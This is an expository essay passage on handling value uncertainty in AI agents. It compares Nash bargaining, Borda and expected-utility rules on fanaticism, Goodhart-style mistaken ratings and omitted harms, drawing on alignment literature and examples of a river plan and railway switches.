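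Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested how well models negotiate when the payoffs are explicit. Ali had a single model speak for three groups in turn, with instructions to score as highly as possible for whichever group it was representing. The first representative asked for a plan, the second made a single offer, and then all three voted on it. If any of them voted against the offer, every group received its fallback payoff.

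Ali ran 60 games with the model Qwen3-Next-80B. In every game, the representative whose group stood to lose asked for a plan that was good for all three groups. The proposer offered such a plan only 6 times, although two of the four available plans qualified. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31, about as many as random choice would produce. The voting worked much better. The representatives approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and they always voted against offers that would have made their own group lose points.

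In an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1, majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, each at one group's expense, while a unanimity rule passed only two, both of which benefited everyone. Delegates in a parliament of moral theories would have the same difficulty finding compromises. They would also have to work out what each plan was worth on their theory, whereas Ali's representatives could read those values from a list.

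## Can an improbable or mistaken hypothesis still take control?

If an agent maximizes expected utility over hypotheses, a hypothesis with almost no credence can determine the choice if its utilities are large enough. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Heiyau is almost sure that insects feel nothing. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human. (The 2019 draft gives a much higher ratio, which does not fit this number.) If her credence that insects can suffer is far above one in a billion, she maximizes expected utility by spending almost all her time, money and energy on them, even though she is almost certain that this will achieve nothing.

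Nash bargaining prevents an improbable hypothesis from taking control merely because its stakes are enormous. Suppose Heiyau has credence 0.01 in the insect hypothesis and must divide a budget between insects and people. If the disagreement point is the worst available level of utility on each hypothesis, 1 per cent of the budget goes to insects. Because the rule is scale invariant, multiplying every utility on the insect hypothesis by a trillion would not change that share.

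Plant welcomes similar results from proportional shares. A donor might have almost no credence in a religion on which conversion saves people from eternal damnation. Maximising expected utility could send everything to the religion's charity, but under proportional shares it gets almost nothing. Peter Singer holds that people in rich countries should give away much of what they have. Someone with 10 per cent credence in that view would give away roughly 10 per cent.

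This protection works only between hypotheses. Whether insects feel anything is arguably a question of fact. If Heiyau is confident that all suffering counts equally and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that insects are sentient, the expected utilities on her main hypothesis already include the huge number of insects, and bargaining does nothing to reduce the effect of that number.

Plant accepts a difference of this kind. He thinks it is not a mistake to prefer a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives to saving one life for certain. But he thinks it is a mistake to prefer converting someone to a religion that has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, even if conversion would then be worth a billion lives. Saving the billion lives is unlikely but would certainly be valuable, whereas the conversion is certain to happen but probably worthless. However, whether a religion is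 true also looks like a question of fact, so a designer could change the result just by reclassifying the uncertainty.

### A weak bargaining position

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that an improbable hypothesis can still prevail under Nash bargaining. Suppose hypothesis 1 favours option x and hypothesis 2, which has very little credence, favours option y. The agent can choose x, y or a lottery between them. We can find out when it chooses y outright by starting with y certain and moving a tiny probability ε to x.

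1. The gain on hypothesis 1 rises by the fraction ε(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) / (u₁(y) − d₁).
2. The gain on hypothesis 2 falls by the fraction ε(u₂(y) − u₂(x)) / (u₂(y) − d₂).
3. Nash bargaining weighs these fractions by credence. If the weighted fall is larger than the weighted rise, the move does not help. Larger moves don't help either, because each further step towards x brings a smaller proportional rise and a larger proportional fall.

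The agent therefore chooses y if

p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) / (u₁(y) − d₁)] × [(u₂(y) − d₂) / (u₂(y) − u₂(x))]

Suppose hypothesis 1 has credence 0.99. On hypothesis 1, y is 1 unit worse than x, and the disagreement point is 1,000 units worse than y. On hypothesis 2, the disagreement point is as bad as x. The right-hand side is then 1/1,000 × 1, or 0.001, and the left-hand side is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. Because the left-hand side is larger, the agent takes y with certainty, and would do so for any credence in hypothesis 2 above about 0.1 per cent.

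This happens because y already gives hypothesis 1 a gain of 1,000, so one more unit hardly changes the product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say hypothesis 1 has a very weak bargaining position. They add that this explanation will not reassure anyone who finds such a choice fanatical, and that it is unclear whether the condition holds in realistic cases.

Each fraction in the condition compares two differences within a single hypothesis, so an improbable hypothesis cannot satisfy it by having larger numbers. The outcome depends mostly on how bad the fallback is for the probable hypothesis. If the fallback gives each hypothesis its worst level on the Pareto frontier, y is the worst point for hypothesis 1, and hypothesis 2 gets only a 1 per cent chance.

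Other fallbacks are less safe. Suppose only plans A and C are available for the river, and the wildlife hypothesis has credence 0.01. The agent chooses C outright if the fallback for farms is below −990. If the agent uses the worst available levels as fallbacks, adding a dominated plan like F but worth −1,000 for farms would be enough to make it choose C.

### Which emergencies count?

Limiting the influence of improbable hypotheses is risky, because one of them may be right about something terrible. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that someone almost certain of consequentialism might still be right to refuse to kill one person for a somewhat greater good, because killing is so seriously wrong under theories that forbid it. But if this person has 2 per cent credence in such a theory and no third option, the Nash lottery gives a 98 per cent probability of killing.

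Defenders of expected utility also point out that fanaticism arises under factual uncertainty, where most of them accept it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any theory that avoids fanaticism is objectionably timid. Such a theory sometimes rejects a tiny reduction in the probability of a payoff, however much larger the payoff becomes. Plant replies that most people find fanaticism troubling under both moral and factual uncertainty, so avoiding it in even one of them is an advantage.

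As Jenny's joint bargain showed, Nash bargaining can respond to an emergency if, on the hypothesis in question, the choice matters far more than most others. Suppose the agent bargains jointly over 25 unrelated yes-or-no choices. On hypothesis 1, with credence 0.95, all 25 matter equally. On hypothesis 2, with credence 0.05, only one matters, and the two hypotheses disagree about it. Bargaining over that choice alone would give hypothesis 2 a 5 per cent chance of prevailing. In the joint bargain, with the worst available levels as the disagreement point, hypothesis 2 is certain to prevail, because the concession lowers the gain on hypothesis 1 only from 25 to 24.

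If hypothesis 2 instead conflicted with hypothesis 1 on all 25 choices and implied that they were equally important, it would get 5 per cent of what it favoured, however terrible the alternative was by its standards. A moral theory therefore gains no extra influence by implying that nearly everything we do is an atrocity.

The concession also depends on the fallback. At every point on the Pareto frontier, the 24 undisputed choices are settled as hypothesis 1 favours. If the fallback is set at each hypothesis's worst level on the frontier, those 24 choices no longer count as gains, and hypothesis 2's chance returns to 5 per cent. In the joint bargain, as in the earlier case where a 1 per cent hypothesis prevailed, the probable hypothesis had a low fallback. A low fallback makes a concession small relative to the probable hypothesis's gains, whether or not the improbable hypothesis has identified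 a real emergency.

### One mistaken rating

A hypothesis can also be wrong about particular plans, especially if its utilities come from a trained model. An agent that searches many plans for the highest rating is likely to find one that is rated too high by mistake. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people or machines optimize for it.

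Suppose the search produces plan G, which would line the riverbed with concrete and ruin the fields. The plan is unlike any previous input to the model of farm output, which rates it at 10,000. The wildlife hypothesis correctly rates it at 0.01. The credences are still 0.55 and 0.45.

| Rule | Choice from A, B, C, G |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, original units | G |
| Borda | G |
| Relative utilitarianism over the menu | G |
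| Random dictatorship | 55% G, 45% C |
| Nash, worst levels on the Pareto frontier | 55% G, 45% C |
| Nash without lotteries, doing nothing as the disagreement point | B |

Plan G has a Borda score of 2.1, against 1.45 for B. Nash bargaining limits G to a 55 per cent chance, and raising the mistaken rating from 10,000 to a trillion would not increase it. But a 55 per cent chance of ruin is still very bad, and the error has also removed the compromise, because plan B now seems to provide less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the best farm level, down from 70 per cent. A much smaller error would also do damage, since Nash bargaining starts to move from B towards G once the mistaken rating exceeds about 12.7, and drops B entirely above about 23.

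The last row of the table assumes that doing nothing is worth 0 for farms and 0.3 for wildlife. Plans A and G are both worse than that for wildlife, so they are ineligible. Plan C gives farms no gain, which leaves B. This fallback in effect gives each hypothesis a veto over plans that are worse than doing nothing by its own measure.

This protection is easy to lose. An agent that can use lotteries gives G a 39 per cent chance and C the rest, because on the wildlife hypothesis the chance of C makes up for the risk of G. Even without lotteries, the veto stops only plans below the line. If G were worth 0.31 for wildlife, it would be eligible and would easily beat B. An agent that searches hard will tend to find plans just above the line. *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) describes this as doing almost what the agent would have done anyway while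 narrowly avoiding what is forbidden. A mistaken hypothesis can also block good plans. If the wildlife hypothesis wrongly rated doing nothing at 0.8, plan B would be ineligible too, however little credence that hypothesis had.

A single error can cause disaster when an agent has only one value function. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers a finite set of possible states of the world, each with a human value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the agent's values differ from human values in at most a given fraction of the states. If people value some states more than others but none at 1, allowing even one error permits a value function that leads to the worst state as optimization increases. The theorem does not show that training is likely to produce this function.

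In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the setting valued at 0 makes the trains crash. The agent has the first three values right but rates the crash at 1, so it crashes the trains.

Adding a second, correct hypothesis can help. Suppose the mistaken hypothesis has credence 0.55 and the correct one 0.45. Expected utility, Borda and relative utilitarianism over the menu all select the best setting, as does Nash bargaining with the worst available levels as the disagreement point. Random dictatorship still causes a crash 55 per cent of the time. Nash bargaining does too if the disagreement point is the worst levels on the Pareto frontier, because the best setting and the crash are the only undominated settings and the two hypotheses rank them in opposite ways. Borda avoids the crash because the best setting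 comes first in one ranking and second in the other, while the crash comes last in one of them. The other successful rules avoid it because both hypotheses rate the best setting at 0.9 and ratings cannot exceed 1, so the mistaken hypothesis can rate the crash only slightly higher. Limiting farm ratings to 12 would likewise keep Nash bargaining and relative utilitarianism at plan B, but Borda would still select G because it ignores the size of the difference.

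### Does uncertainty about values prevent the problem?

Armstrong argues that Goodhart's law loses its force if the agent's uncertainty about values is broad enough. He imagines a robot that loses 1 point for each turn it takes to reach a flag. Its designers add a penalty of 100 for running over a baby, so it goes around the baby and crushes some vases. If the robot instead treats the baby as one example of things people value, it can estimate that about one in six unfamiliar objects matters, with a penalty of 10 for crushing each one that does. It then takes a longer route that crosses only two objects, with an expected loss of about 12.3 points.

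Abram Demski's reply, *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?*, points out that a weighted mixture of flawed value functions is another flawed value function. A weight sets the rate at which the agent trades one function against another, but it does not reserve any share of the outcome for that function. If the correct function has a weight below one half, the best plan for the mixture may reduce the correct function to its lowest possible value because the other functions together gain more.

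The discussion under the post mentions a credence-weighted product as an alternative, because it would never make reducing any function to zero worthwhile. This is the Nash product with the zero of each function as its disagreement point. It gives limited protection in the river case. With (0, 0) as the disagreement point and no lotteries, the agent selects G outright, and would do so even if G were worth only about 0.0001 for wildlife. The product prevents a function from being reduced to exactly zero, but a large enough gain under a mistaken hypothesis can justify reducing it to almost any level above zero.

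How the agent represents possible errors also matters. *All I know is Goodhart* shows that an agent that knows its measure may be wrong, but thinks errors in either direction equally likely, still maximizes the flawed measure because the errors cancel in the average. Suppose the farm model's rating of G might be too low or too high, so that the true value is equally likely to be 20,000 or 0. The average is still 10,000, and Nash bargaining still gives G a 55 per cent chance.

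But suppose the agent treats the two possibilities as separate hypotheses with credence 0.275 each. With the worst levels on the frontier as the disagreement point, it then gives G about a 28 per cent chance and B the remaining 72. On the hypothesis that G is worthless to farms, only A and B provide any farm output, so the agent again has a reason to compromise. For an agent that bargains, it may therefore be safer to represent serious doubts about a model as rival hypotheses than to average over them, provided the designer has thought of those doubts.

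A later post, *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019), lists conditions under which maximizing a mixture is reasonable. The agent should rescale the value functions so that none dominates through extreme numbers, and should include any diminishing returns. Results are also better if the Pareto frontier is rounded, so that compromises satisfy every function fairly well. Armstrong says rescaling entirely removes the problem of extreme numbers. It does stop a mistaken function from having more influence than its credence allows, but G still wins after rescaling, with 0.55 against 0.45 for C, because the mistaken rating is now the top of the farm scale.

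Armstrong's hardest condition is that the correct value function must be among the candidates and must not have an unfairly low credence. He describes a robot with 50.1 per cent credence in a reward for staying on the left and 49.9 per cent in a reward for staying on the right. It maximizes the weighted sum by staying on the left forever. If each function was equally likely to become the favourite, this policy was the best one in advance by either function's standard. That defence fails if human values are complex and the learning method favours simple hypotheses, since the correct hypothesis will then tend to be improbable. Rules that limit improbable hypotheses to a small share of influence would then limit the correct one too.

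### Harms that no hypothesis registers

The protections described so far work only if at least one hypothesis counts the harm. Suppose a town downstream drinks from the river, but neither hypothesis includes its water supply. A new version of plan B discharges farm waste near the town and is worth 7.01 on the farm hypothesis and 0.701 on the wildlife hypothesis. The new version is better than the original plan B on both hypotheses, so every rule that rejects dominated options rejects the clean original, and vetoes do not prevent this.

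Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. If optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could do better by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an included one.

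The proof requires only that the objective is continuous and increases with each attribute it includes. If every hypothesis meets these conditions, so does their weighted sum, and so does their Nash product wherever all the gains are positive. Combining such hypotheses therefore does not protect the attributes they all omit any better.

Such losses can build up after initial gains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a content recommender that should balance advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. If its objective includes only the first two, total value rises at first but then falls as the system further reduces the other two. The same eventually happens whichever two attributes the objective includes. They also give conditions under which the loss has no limit, including that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

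If some hypothesis includes the town, Nash bargaining can protect it better than a credence-weighted sum. Suppose the agent divides 100 units of water among farms, wildlife and the town. The hypotheses favoring each use have credences of 0.55, 0.44 and 0.01, and each values only its own use, in proportion to the water that use gets. Nash bargaining with zero water as the disagreement point gives them 55, 44 and 1 units. A weighted sum that counts a unit of water equally under each hypothesis gives all 100 units to the farms. Even under Nash bargaining, the town may not get enough water to drink.

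A commenter on Demski's post suggests that the correct values need not be among the hypotheses, as long as some hypothesis objects to every plan that the correct values would rule out. Nash bargaining without lotteries can enforce such objections through the fallback, but each extra veto makes it harder to find a plan that every hypothesis allows. In a comment on Armstrong's earlier post, Wei Dai asks what happens if the designers assign a harm a value of zero and include no uncertainty about it. The agent would then be certain that the harm doesn't matter, and it is unclear how it could discover their mistake. Armstrong replies that this part of his proposal is still undeveloped.

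Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit how hard the agent optimizes, such as a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the best-rated fraction of a set of actions. If G is among the top 100 of 1,000 ordinary river plans, an agent that draws from the top 10 per cent has a 1 per cent chance of selecting it. This also gives the town some protection, because ordinary plans seldom poison anyone's water and the agent isn't searching for the rare ones that gain a little by doing so. The protection depends on most of the original plans being harmless, and the agent gives up some of the benefit of finding the best plan.
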